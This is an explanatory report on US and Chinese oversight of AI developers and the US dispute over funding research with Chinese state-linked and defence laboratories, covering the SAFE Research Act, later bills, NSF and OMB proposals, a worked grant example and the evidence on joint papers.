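# Oversight of AI developers in China and the United States, and the dispute over funding research with state-linked labs

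## Who builds AI in the two countries, and what makes a lab state-linked

China and the United States develop most of the world's advanced AI, and they supervise its developers through different laws and agencies. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the leading models. China also has private developers, alongside universities and research institutes that the government founded, funds or directs. American scientists often publish with colleagues at those institutions, sometimes while holding US government grants, and some members of Congress want to stop these collaborations. The dispute is mostly about military technology, but one argument for cutting US funding is that a lab answering to the Chinese state faces weaker checks on the AI it builds.

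One example of the disputed work is a paper on target tracking by an engineering professor at Syracuse University and researchers from the National Key Laboratory of Radar Signal Processing at Xidian University, a Chinese school known for military electronics. The research, supported by an $800,000 US Air Force grant, used a recurrent neural network, a type of AI model suited to sequences of data, to follow moving objects. In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) treat the paper as a serious security risk because the same methods can improve missile tracking and because one of the laboratory's Chinese names contains the words "national defence", which its English name leaves out. They do not allege that anyone broke the law. Their publisher, the Center for Research Security & Integrity, is a US non-profit that argues for tighter rules.

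In September 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SAFE Research Act, a bill under which scientists could lose federal funding over ties of this sort. It would have applied to civilian work too. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) gave the example of a study in which the National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities searched data from 8,575 tumours for new immunotherapy targets. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill, a decision the Asian American Scholar Forum welcomed in *Victory for American Research* (2025). The measure's sponsor, John Moolenaar, has since introduced a successor. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), he was still urging Congress to pass it.

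### The kinds of state tie

Most organisations that do AI research have some connection to a government, so calling a lab "state-linked" means little without specifying the connection. Seven kinds of connection matter here, and most have an American counterpart.

| Tie | Example in China | Example in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founding and budget | Government backing sustains the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research centre. | The Department of Energy owns Argonne National Laboratory and pays a contractor to run it. |
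| Appointment of leaders | The Communist Party's central leadership chooses the president of Tsinghua University. | The US president nominates the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, subject to Senate approval. |
| Party committee | The president of a public university works under its Party committee. Companies must also let Party members organise inside the firm. | None. |
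| Defence designation | The government designates Xidian's radar laboratory as a national defence laboratory. | The nearest equivalents belong to the armed forces, such as the Naval Research Laboratory. |
| State shareholding | In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, with a board seat. | The government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. |
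| Government contracts | SenseTime, a computer-vision company, has sold facial-recognition systems to police forces. | In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. |
| Legal power to compel | The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. | The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first. |

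The power to compel covers every organisation in a country, so it cannot distinguish one Chinese laboratory from another. The SAFE Research Act nevertheless used a similar criterion. Besides naming a dozen government lists, the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) defined a "hostile foreign entity" by two tests. First, the entity had to be owned, controlled or directed by an adversary government, or merely subject to its "jurisdiction or influence". Any organisation in China meets this test. Second, the entity had to perform or support certain functions, which ranged from weapons work to censorship and the development of "critical technologies", so a private AI company could plausibly meet this test too. Two associations of American universities complained of "enormously broad definitions", according to AIP, the American Institute of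 Physics.

Moolenaar's later House bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), drops the two tests and relies on lists that US agencies keep. The lists are easier to apply, but they do not track state ties closely. Stoff and colleagues identified 45 Chinese defence laboratories with American co-authors and found only six on the Pentagon's list of problematic foreign institutions.

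Governments set up and fund state research institutes, whose work may still be entirely civilian. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes several in the network that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The network's members include universities, government-backed centres and research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of the ministry's groups provides research and technical services to the government and supports industry bodies. It also works in the military industry, including on what it describes as testing services.

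A defence laboratory carries an official military purpose, and usually sits inside a university or a state company. Stoff and colleagues distinguish four types:

- Defence Science and Technology Key Laboratories, which the armed forces' equipment department set up together with SASTIND, the state agency for the defence industry. Xidian's radar laboratory has a name of this type.
- Defence Core Discipline Laboratories, mostly at the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long military ties.
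- "Type B" laboratories under the Ministry of Education. No military-affiliated body supervises them, but they hold certification as mainly engaged in defence research.
- State key laboratories that SASTIND supervises although their names do not mention defence.

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba is a listed e-commerce and cloud-computing company whose Qwen models are used by developers around the world. Both publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), government support played a substantial part in the rise of such models in China but was not the only cause. Singer and colleagues note that DeepSeek's chief executive was quickly invited to meet Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping after the company's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025.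 Such meetings may bring favours or pressure, but they do not give the state ownership or command of the company. DeepSeek's clearest ties to the Party and the state are those that any Chinese company has, namely the Party's right to organise inside it and the state's legal power to compel it.

Military-civil fusion makes all these distinctions harder to draw. Under this Chinese policy, civilian institutions and the armed forces share research, staff and technology with each other. SASTIND helps administer at least 58 civilian universities to promote this sharing. *AI entanglements*, a study by the Berlin think tank MERICS, shows the effect. It examined nearly 37,000 AI papers that European and Chinese researchers wrote together between 2017 and 2022. In 16,386 of them, a Chinese co-author worked at an institution that the military controls or has close ties with. That count excludes Tsinghua,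 which does military AI research and trains army students but also does a lot of other work.

Chinese institutions vary widely in their ability and mandate to support defence work, according to Stoff and colleagues, who are critical of collaboration. They therefore reject a literal reading of the policy, which would make every Chinese science department an arm of the military. The US military also funds a lot of university science, including the Syracuse paper. Stoff and colleagues argue that the difference is openness, because American universities generally publish their research, whereas a Chinese defence laboratory has a duty to look for military uses and can classify whatever it finds.

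### Grants, joint papers and acknowledgements

A federal research grant is money that an agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) awards, usually to a university, for a particular project. It pays for salaries, students and equipment. Published papers list each author's institution and, in the acknowledgements, the grants that supported the work. A paper can therefore list a Chinese co-author and an American grant even if the co-author received none of the grant money. Chinese partners often have their own funding. The Syracuse paper also credited China's national science foundation and a Chinese programme that brings in foreign experts, and MERICS found that 80 percent of the joint European papers that disclosed a funder had Chinese funding.

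Acknowledgements are still the main evidence of how far American money supports this work. Stoff and colleagues listed more than 200 Chinese laboratories that they knew or suspected to be defence laboratories, and searched a publication database for articles those laboratories had written with American institutions between January 2019 and July 2025. After they checked each laboratory's status, 1,793 articles remained, of which 313 credited US federal funding. They looked up the grant numbers in public spending records and found that the awards totalled $943.5 million.

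That figure is the full value of every grant Stoff and colleagues could trace, all of it awarded on the American side. It doesn't measure the cost of the joint papers or the amount that reached China. About 72 percent came from the NSF, and many NSF awards fund large multi-year centres that universities, laboratories and companies share, so one joint paper can add a centre's entire budget to the total. Stoff and colleagues left out $247 billion in Energy Department contracts for running whole facilities because including them would mislead. The same objection applies, to a lesser degree, to the NSF centres.

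Other errors make the count too low. Some authors do not name their funders, ten grants had no usable public record, and the search left out hundreds of Chinese laboratories that do defence research without the official label. The label itself is sometimes uncertain. The State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy, at Central South University, accounts for 80 of the 313 federally funded papers, yet the Chinese government does not appear to call it a defence laboratory in public. Stoff and colleagues infer its status from other evidence, including an archived web page from 2019 that mentioned materials for "strategic weapons". They make a good case, but about a quarter of the count of federally funded papers depends on this inference.

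Money is only part of the complaint. Senator Jim Banks said in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research from China* that the Chinese Communist Party should get no American research funding "directly or indirectly", and nearly everything in dispute concerns indirect support. A laboratory that pays its own way in a partnership can still learn which approaches failed, how to run a difficult process, and what the raw data looked like before it was cleaned up for publication. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Two chemists spent six or seven years at the University of Idaho, where they worked on explosives and related compounds under American military grants, and then took posts at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. The 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives therefore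 counts co-authorship, data sharing and joint supervision of students under a federal award as collaboration, even if no money changes hands.

How much a Chinese laboratory gains in these ways is unknown. Stoff and colleagues call publication data a crude measure of what partners exchange. The uncertainty matters most for fundamental research, the basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. Anyone in Xi'an can read a published paper on target tracking, whoever wrote it. A ban on working together can therefore protect only what is never published, and the American side also loses whatever it was learning from the Chinese side. MERICS accepts that real transfers of knowledge may happen during the research itself, but says that knowledge in AI increasingly flows both ways.

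### Oversight and three test cases

State ties give officials power over a laboratory without showing anyone else what it does. Oversight is the power of someone outside a developer to learn what it does, test its models, and stop or penalise it, so its parts have to be considered separately. Safety requirements are the duties a developer must meet before or while it uses a model, such as testing whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Transparency to the public concerns what the developer has to publish. Accountability covers who investigates when something goes wrong, who can impose a fine or a shutdown, and whether injured people can sue.

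A developer can be strong on one of these three parts and weak on another. Chinese defence laboratories answer to ministries and military bodies, yet only two of the 45 that Stoff and colleagues studied used the word "defence" in any English version of their names. A private company might publish long safety reports in a country where no agency can order it to delay a launch. Cutting a research grant restricts what American scientists may do, but it provides none of the three parts and doesn't change how open the Chinese laboratory is.

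Much also depends on how a developer uses its model, and three cases bring out the differences between the Chinese and American rules.

A company that offers a chatbot to the public runs the model on computers it controls, and people reach it through an app or website. The service has a launch date and users who can complain, and a regulator can order the company to change or withdraw it.

A lab can use a model internally without anyone outside knowing that it exists. A company might use such a model to write code or speed up its own research, and a defence laboratory might use one to track aircraft. Rules that take effect when a product goes on sale don't apply to these models, even if they are more capable than anything the developer has released.

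When a developer releases a model as open weights, outsiders can test it for themselves, which they cannot do with an internal model. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Baidu, which long kept its models closed, has joined DeepSeek and Alibaba in releasing some models this way. A regulator in Beijing can examine such a model before release, but afterwards it may be running in the United States in a version its developer has never seen.

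## American rules on funding research with Chinese institutions

US agencies judge a research partnership with China by who the partner is, what the American scientist has disclosed and which agency funds the work. None of the rules described here depends on whether the partner tests its AI models for safety or whether a regulator oversees it. As of December 2026, a scientist with a civilian grant can still write papers with most Chinese laboratories. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House and the NSF have all proposed to restrict or end that freedom.

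An invented case helps show what each rule does. A computer scientist at an American university holds an NSF grant that runs from 2023 to 2028. In 2024 she published a paper on image recognition with two researchers at Zhejiang Lab and credited the grant in the acknowledgements. Zhejiang Lab is an institute in Hangzhou that the provincial government founded in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, so its main ties to the state are its founding and its budget. Each side paid its own costs, and they exchanged only code and results they meant to publish. In 2027 she will apply for another grant.

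US agencies keep more than a dozen lists of foreign organisations that they restrict for various reasons, and the lists change often. Some of the rules depend on whether Zhejiang Lab is listed, so parts of the case have one answer if it is and another if it is not.

### The rules in force

The oldest rule, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), protects the openness of fundamental research. President Reagan issued it in 1985 because American officials had worried since the early 1980s that the Soviet Union was collecting military know-how from university laboratories. Under the directive, the government must classify fundamental research if national security requires control over it. Otherwise, agencies may not restrict how federally funded scientists conduct or report it, except where a statute allows them to. The directive does not cover proprietary research or industrial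 design.

The 2024 paper is fundamental research, so the grant remains in place, but NSDD-189 would not protect the grant from an act of Congress. A ban that an agency imposes on its own authority is harder to reconcile with the directive, although the agency could argue that declining to fund research differs from restricting it.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, requires grant applicants to declare their appointments at other institutions, paid or unpaid, and all the research support they receive, including support in kind. It also requires universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run a research security programme. Applicants do not have to declare co-authorship under the memorandum. The NSF collects the names of an applicant's recent co-authors, but it uses them to avoid choosing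 reviewers with a conflict of interest.

The scientist therefore keeps her grant. She could lose it if Zhejiang Lab had given her a visiting professorship or free computing time and she had hidden it, because the NSF can end a grant over a false disclosure and refer serious cases to prosecutors. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars federal research awards to anyone taking part in a "malign" foreign talent recruitment programme, such as a contract that rewards a researcher for passing on technology without permission.

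The Defense Department has its own list of foreign institutions that engage in problematic activity, such as improper technology transfer, which Section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 told it to identify. Congress later used this "1286 list" to restrict Pentagon funding for fundamental research in collaboration with certain Chinese and Russian institutions. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that the fiscal 2026 defence bill extended the restriction for a year and kept the department's power to grant waivers case by case. The Association of American Universities summarised the same section a little differently in *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, saying that the restriction applies if an individual receives support from an institution on the list.

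Neither version affects an NSF grant, so the scientist keeps hers even if Zhejiang Lab is on the 1286 list. If the Air Force were paying for the joint work, she would probably need a waiver.

The Pentagon can also put pressure on a whole university. Peck reported in October, in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026), that it had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. More than 80 collaborations ended as a result of its audits, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP. A university under this pressure might well ask the scientist to drop Zhejiang Lab, whatever the NSF allows.

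Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires universities to report to the Education Department twice a year on gifts from foreign sources, and contracts with them, worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year. The 2024 paper involved no payment, so there is nothing to report. If Zhejiang Lab had paid the university $300,000 towards a joint project, the university would have had to report the money but could have kept it without losing the grant. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, the NSF also requires an annual report on foreign financial support.

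The Commerce Department's Entity List is an export control. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation American goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations needs a licence. The list does not forbid Americans to meet the organisation's staff, exchange published work with them or write papers together. The regulations also generally do not cover fundamental research results that scientists intend to publish.

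If Zhejiang Lab were on the Entity List, the 2024 paper would still have been lawful and the grant would remain in place. The scientist would need a licence to ship the lab a server containing Nvidia chips or to send it a company's unpublished software. An organisation can be on the list without being a defence laboratory. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is best known for civilian work.

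### The SAFE Research Act

Moolenaar's first bill, the *SAFE Research Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would have made a scientist's past and present contacts a reason to deny them research funding. It would have applied to awards for science, technology, engineering and mathematics research at universities, and its scope depended on four definitions.

- A **covered individual** is someone who contributes substantially to a federally funded project and whom the agency designates as such. In practice this means the lead scientist and other senior staff. The definition comes from an earlier defence act.
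- A **covered research collaborator** is a person in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or affiliated with an organisation there, with whom the applicant has worked in the previous five years. Joint research, a joint paper or a shared grant is enough, and so is having formally supervised the person as a graduate student or postdoctoral fellow.
- An **affiliation** is any partnership, agreement, or research or teaching relationship, including a visiting professorship.
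- A **hostile foreign entity** is an organisation from one of those countries that is on any of twelve US lists, or that meets the bill's tests of state influence and sensitive work. An organisation also qualifies if it has taken part in a foreign talent recruitment programme within the previous ten years.

The sensitive functions included academic collaboration that "materially contributes" to any of the others, so a civilian university could qualify through its work with a weapons laboratory.

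The main ban would have barred agencies from giving an award to a covered individual if she or her research collaborators were affiliated with a hostile foreign entity when she applied, or had been at any time in the previous five years. Affiliations that ended within 90 days of the bill becoming law would not have counted. Applicants would have had to disclose five years of collaborators, gifts, conference appearances and academic posts connected with the four countries, and any travel there.

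While the award lasted, the scientist also could not remain affiliated with a hostile foreign entity or with a collaborator who belonged to one. For five years afterwards, she would need a senior official's written permission to share unpublished results or expertise from the project with such an entity. A separate clause would have cut off all Pentagon money to any university that kept a partnership with such an entity.

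The bill exempted only two programmes for small businesses and agencies' own administrative purchases. Agency heads and certain senior officials could waive the ban on new awards, or the Pentagon's ban on universities, if they found a waiver to be in the national security interest. They had to explain the waiver to Congress within 30 days of making an award. They could not waive the conditions that applied during an award.

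The computer scientist would probably keep her current grant, because the ban applied to new awards. Her 2027 application would probably fail even if Zhejiang Lab were not on any list. The lab is under Chinese jurisdiction and works on AI, which the US government treats as a critical technology, so it would very likely count as a hostile foreign entity.

The 90-day exception seems to help her, since the joint project ended in 2024. But the ban also covered her collaborators' affiliations, and her two co-authors still work at Zhejiang Lab, which she cannot change. Read literally, the bill would have made her seek a waiver or wait until 2029, when the paper would fall outside the five-year period. The bill could also be read more generously, because the ban refers to a "research collaborator" but the bill defines a "covered research collaborator". Officials would have had to decide whether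 someone she no longer worked with still counted.

Zhang (2025) reported in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* that the House split along party lines on the defence bill containing the measure. The Senate passed a version without it, with bipartisan support. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that the ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions in the CHIPS and Science Act.

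When negotiators removed the measure in December 2025, they also dropped two narrower proposals, according to McKenzie. One would have stopped universities with Pentagon research funding from signing contracts with certain countries and foreign entities, starting in 2027. The other would have barred the lead scientists on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years.

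### The 2026 bill

Moolenaar introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act on 19 May 2026, and it has a companion bill in the Senate. The House version would bar anyone from using a federal research award to collaborate with an organisation on a US restricted list, or with an individual "associated with" one. The bill does not define that phrase, and it contains no five-year look-back or new disclosure form.

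The bill bans only collaboration that forms part of a federal award, so a scientist could apparently still work with a listed organisation on a separate project that no federal award supports. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes the ban more broadly, as blocking work with listed organisations while a researcher holds a federal grant.

An agency head could waive the ban to advance national security, as under the earlier bill. The new bill would also allow a waiver for a collaboration that is essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or national security purpose and that the researchers cannot reasonably replace. A vaccine study that needs samples found only in China might qualify. The agency would have to tell Congress who was getting the waiver, why, and what precautions it had taken.

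The bill names fourteen lists and allows the president and three cabinet secretaries to designate others. Several of them have little to do with research. One covers telecommunications equipment and services, and another names foreign companies whose details the Commerce Department could not verify. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, tells staff in its guidance on a similar set of lists that they rest on different laws and carry different restrictions. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objects that the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, for example, is mainly about military supply chains and does not prohibit civilian science. That is right about the list's original purpose, but Congress can attach a funding ban to any list.

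Under this bill, the scientist would keep her grant, and her 2024 paper would not count against her. She could continue using the grant for work with Zhejiang Lab unless the lab were listed, in which case she would have to stop or obtain a waiver.

### Agency proposals and the fiscal 2027 defence bill

The NSF has proposed much the same ban without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 it was planning a pilot called TRUST, which would have let some proposals that raised security concerns go through a process to reduce the risk, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information regarding proposal and award policies and procedures*. On 8 July, the agency announced in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that no such precautions would be enough for organisations on US restricted lists.

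Under the plan, senior staff on an NSF project could not collaborate on it with a listed organisation or its employees. While the award lasted, they also could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research support from one, even for unrelated work. The plan covers twelve lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. The lists name hundreds of leading Chinese institutions, according to SEJ's news summary *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

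Scientists and their universities would have to certify that they complied. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warned that a knowingly or recklessly false certification could bring penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It also noted that the letter did not define "research collaboration". Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* told the institute's researchers not to assume that their usual publication practices would still be allowed.

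The NSF published a second draft of its grant rules on 28 October, after more than 3,000 comments on the first. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, welcomed two features of the new version: the ban now refers to named lists, and scientists may still attend international conferences where people exchange information openly. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that the restrictions were still only a proposal on 4 December.

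The plan does not apply retroactively, so the scientist would not lose her grant or her 2027 application because of the 2024 paper. If Zhejiang Lab were listed, though, she would have to keep it out of the new project and give up any post or funding she had from it.

On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets common rules for federal grants, published a proposal to stop grant money from supporting any collaboration with a foreign adversary country unless a law expressly allowed it or a political appointee approved it. The proposal would make the lists almost irrelevant. Without one of these exceptions, a scientist could not use a grant to work with Zhejiang Lab or any other Chinese institution, even on astronomy.

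OMB cited the Wolf Amendment as a precedent. That law bars NASA and the White House science office from funding work with China, but Zhang notes that it applies only to bilateral projects. The OMB rule would also cover multinational projects, so a single Chinese member could force Americans on federal grants to leave a large physics consortium.

Congress blocked OMB from issuing its proposed grants rule until 11 December 2026, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a spending text dated 8 December, would extend the block to 19 March 2027. The NSF dropped its plan to align its own rules with OMB's in the autumn, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. The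 agency kept the ban on listed partners.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 is more modest on research funding. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has two relevant sections. Section 221 would extend the limit on fundamental research with certain academic institutions, and Section 216 would write the Pentagon's research security programme into permanent law. Both concern the Defense Department, so neither would affect the NSF grant, whoever the partner was. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

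### The same grant with other partners

Under the NSF's present rules, a scientist who made honest disclosures and broke no export rules keeps the grant when working with any of the partners below. The proposals would treat the partners differently. Beijing Institute of Technology and SenseTime serve as examples of organisations on the Entity List.

| Partner on the 2024 paper | NSF's planned ban, or the 2026 bill | SAFE Research Act |
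|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab, if on no list | Grant survives and joint work can continue | Grant survives, but the 2027 application probably fails |
| Zhejiang Lab, if listed | Grant survives, but joint work under it must stop | Grant survives, but the 2027 application fails |
| A defence laboratory at Beijing Institute of Technology | Grant survives, but joint work under it must stop | Grant survives, but the 2027 application fails |
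| A defence laboratory on no list, at an unlisted university | Grant survives and joint work can continue | Grant survives, but the 2027 application fails |
| A civilian university on no list | Grant survives and joint work can continue | Grant survives; the 2027 application probably fails if the university works on critical technologies |
| SenseTime, a private company | Grant survives, but joint work under it must stop | Grant survives, but the 2027 application fails |

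A ban based on lists would stop the scientist's work with SenseTime but not with a defence laboratory that no US agency had named. Most of the 45 defence laboratories that Stoff and colleagues identified are missing from the 1286 list, though some may appear on other lists or belong to a listed university. The SAFE Research Act would have covered the unnamed laboratories, but only through tests so broad that most Chinese universities with strong engineering departments would probably have failed them too.

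Britain relies more on advice and case-by-case decisions about people and deals. A government unit, the Research Collaboration Advice Team, helps universities assess proposed partnerships, and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, expects grant holders to check their partners. Researchers from many countries, including China, need a security certificate to work on certain sensitive subjects in Britain. Export controls also apply, but they exempt basic research and published information. A British scientist who wrote the same paper with Zhejiang Lab would normally keep her grant if her university had made the proper checks. Ministers might still intervene if the university wanted to sell or license the technology. In 2022 they used the National Security and Investment Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

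## The case for ending public funding of work with Chinese state-linked labs

Supporters of a funding ban think the identity of a research partner matters more than the subject of the research. They argue that a laboratory answering to China's party-state cannot refuse to help the military or the police, that outsiders cannot check whether it is helping them, and that American taxpayers should therefore not pay for work with it. The House Select Committee on China makes this argument mainly about military power, as does the Center for Research Security & Integrity, which published the study of defence laboratories by Stoff, Sava and Eads. Surveillance and repression are more of a concern for Strategy Risks, a firm that sells research on China-related business risks, and the Human Rights Foundation, a New York non-profit that campaigns against dictatorships.

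These groups want different things. Stoff and colleagues asked Congress to pass the SAFE Research Act and urged the government to put all 45 of the defence laboratories they studied on restricted lists. According to Fox News, Strategy Risks called for human rights checks on foreign partners, more openness about foreign co-authors, and limits on work with state-linked labs tied to surveillance and defence. These measures fall well short of a general ban, although commentators soon used the firm's findings to argue for one. The Spectator Australia's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025) presented those findings alongside the SAFE Research Act, then before Congress.

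### Compelled use

Strategy Risks reads China's national security, intelligence, cybersecurity and data security laws as obliging every organisation to share information with the security services, so a Chinese lab cannot refuse. On this view, no Chinese research body is independent of the Communist Party. If a civilian lab finds a better way to recognise people by how they walk, the police can obtain it whatever the scientists intended, and nobody has to tell the foreign partner.

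Stoff and colleagues point out that developing military applications is one of a defence laboratory's main purposes, even when its staff are working on renewable energy or environmental science. The question of whether it could refuse military work therefore rarely arises, and compulsion matters mostly for civilian institutes and universities that have no defence label.

The laws apply to a cancer hospital as much as to an AI institute, so anyone who relies on them alone should want to end all publicly funded research with China, which is close to what the White House budget office proposed in May 2026. In testimony to Congress, Stoff urged a narrower policy, under which the United States and its allies would by default rule out partnerships with Chinese institutions that are part of the military, belong to state-owned defence companies or hold an official defence designation. Exclusion would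 then depend on an institution's purpose rather than on what the state could make it do.

A power to compel disclosure also adds nothing when the research is already public, so the argument is stronger for a project that produces a lot of private know-how than for one that publishes its code and data.

There is better evidence that outsiders cannot check what these laboratories do. *China's State Key Laboratory System*, a study of 469 such laboratories by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the system's opacity as a security problem for the United States. Stoff and colleagues found that the website of the powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University had blank pages for its organisation and academic committee, at least when viewed from North America. Scientists there list some of their past projects only as "XX" or "XXXX", which Chinese institutions often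 do when a programme is classified or sensitive. China is also merging its civilian and defence key laboratories into a single national system, which may make them harder to tell apart.

Stoff and colleagues show that a foreign partner may not learn about a lab's military ties, which is a different problem from unsafe AI. They did not examine whether Chinese labs test their AI models for dangerous capabilities, or who could order a lab to stop using a model.

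American officials often don't know about these partnerships either. Most are informal, and Stoff and colleagues say that grant managers don't monitor them for security risks after an award begins. Universities say they have followed the rules, and agencies say they don't manage their grantees' collaborations. Grant officials have reason to care about scientific merit and spending the money on time, but much less reason to investigate a grantee's co-authors in China.

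Someone might object to taxpayers funding research that helps a Chinese missile laboratory even if the laboratory would have solved the problem by itself. This is an objection to complicity, so evidence that a ban would change nothing in China cannot refute it. Other supporters of a ban predict that it would slow China's military or police, and evidence can count against that prediction. The two arguments often appear together. When John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, says that federal science money should not go to people who "collaborate with China's military and intelligence services", he could be making either one.

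### Weapons and repression

The security premise is that joint research improves weapons China could use against the United States and its allies. The human rights premise is that it improves the tools the Chinese state uses to watch and detain its own people, above all the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. The two premises apply to different research, though supporters of a ban often conflate them. For example, an alloy for hypersonic missiles is of no use to a police force, while software that recognises people by their gait might make little difference in a war but still do great harm in Xinjiang.

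People worried about weapons will look first at defence laboratories, most of which work on materials, radar, explosives and the like, while those worried about repression will look at police research institutes and private surveillance companies such as SenseTime. A rule that covered only state-owned laboratories would miss much of the surveillance industry.

China's scientific progress also affects the two premises differently. If a Chinese lab leads its field, the American partner may learn more than it gives away, which weakens the security case. The lab's lead does not reduce the harm to people whom the police identify with the help of the joint work.

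### The evidence on defence laboratories

The main evidence for the security premise is the February 2026 study by Stoff and colleagues, which identified 1,793 joint papers, 313 of which credited federal funding. They excluded papers with more than 15 authors, on the assumption that people on such large teams may have had little contact with each other, which makes the count more conservative than it might have been.

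Broader definitions of a military partner give much larger numbers. For the testimony to Congress, Stoff counted about 27,000 joint papers over six years with Chinese institutions that were affiliated with the military or supported defence research. *From Innovation to Weaponization*, by the private intelligence company Strider, reports that more than 500 American institutions have published with researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Spectator Australia puts Strider's total at 100,000 instances of collaboration.

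The Select Committee has published its own counts since 2024. According to Stoff and colleagues, the committee examined joint American-Chinese papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged funding from the Defense or Energy Department, and found that more than half had a partner from China's defence research and industrial base. This share covers only joint papers, so it doesn't show how much of the two departments' research involves China.

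The study counts every grant at its full value, so its total of $943.5 million depends far more on the size of the grants than on how much work the partners did together, as the figures for each agency show. The last column divides the value of the grants by the number of papers.

| Funder | Joint papers crediting it | Full value of the grants | Value per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 172 | $676.5 million | $3.9 million |
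| National Institutes of Health | 11 | $82.9 million | $7.5 million |
| Air Force | 22 | $62.1 million | $2.8 million |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 5 | $9.9 million | $2.0 million |
| Navy | 19 | $12.1 million | $0.6 million |
| Army | 48 | $11.7 million | $0.2 million |

The Energy Department's 33 research grants make up the remaining $88.3 million. The department's paper count also includes papers that credit contracts for running whole facilities, so a dollar value per paper would mean little.

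The Army appears on more than four times as many papers as the National Institutes of Health, but its grants total about a seventh as much. To see how this happens, suppose the NSF gives a university $20 million to run a materials centre for five years, and one doctoral student there spends three months on a paper with a defence laboratory. The method adds the full $20 million to the total, although the student's pay for those months might be $10,000.

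The $20 million total is better read as the amount of money that a condition on grants would have governed. Agencies attach their rules to a whole award, so under a ban the entire sum would be at stake if the student carried on. But Stoff and colleagues describe it as money for "US research that involved collaborations" with defence laboratories, and a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the cost of the collaborations.

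Their individual cases are more persuasive than the total. In 2019 an engineer at the University of New Mexico published a paper on a magnetron, a device that produces powerful microwaves. A Navy grant of about $400,000 supported the work as part of a programme on directed-energy weapons, which the Navy wants for defence against drones and other electronic threats. Some co-authors worked at a Chinese defence laboratory for high-power microwaves. The paper also credited Chinese funders, including a laboratory that may answer to a PLA unit, although Stoff and colleagues could not confirm this. They conclude that both governments funded the research for military uses, and it is hard to see another explanation.

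Another 22 federally funded papers had authors at the National Key Laboratory of Computational Physics, which belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex. Its parent institute is on both the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Pentagon's 1286 list. One of the papers described an AI system for simulating large and complex materials, which the American funders wanted for basic science on supercomputers. A co-author at the Chinese laboratory also studies how metals behave under shock, which is relevant to explosives and nuclear weapons. The same paper acknowledged a gift to Princeton from iFlytek, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019 for supporting surveillance. Princeton said the gift supported one professor's basic research.

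Other cases require more inference. A professor at the University of Florida had a $270,000 NSF grant to help car radars work alongside one another, and worked with researchers from Xidian University's defence laboratory for radar on a paper about detecting targets. One of the Chinese grants listed on the paper was for designing radar signals for deception jamming, which feeds false information to an opponent's radar. Stoff and colleagues conclude that China is using the American research to improve its military radar and electronic warfare.

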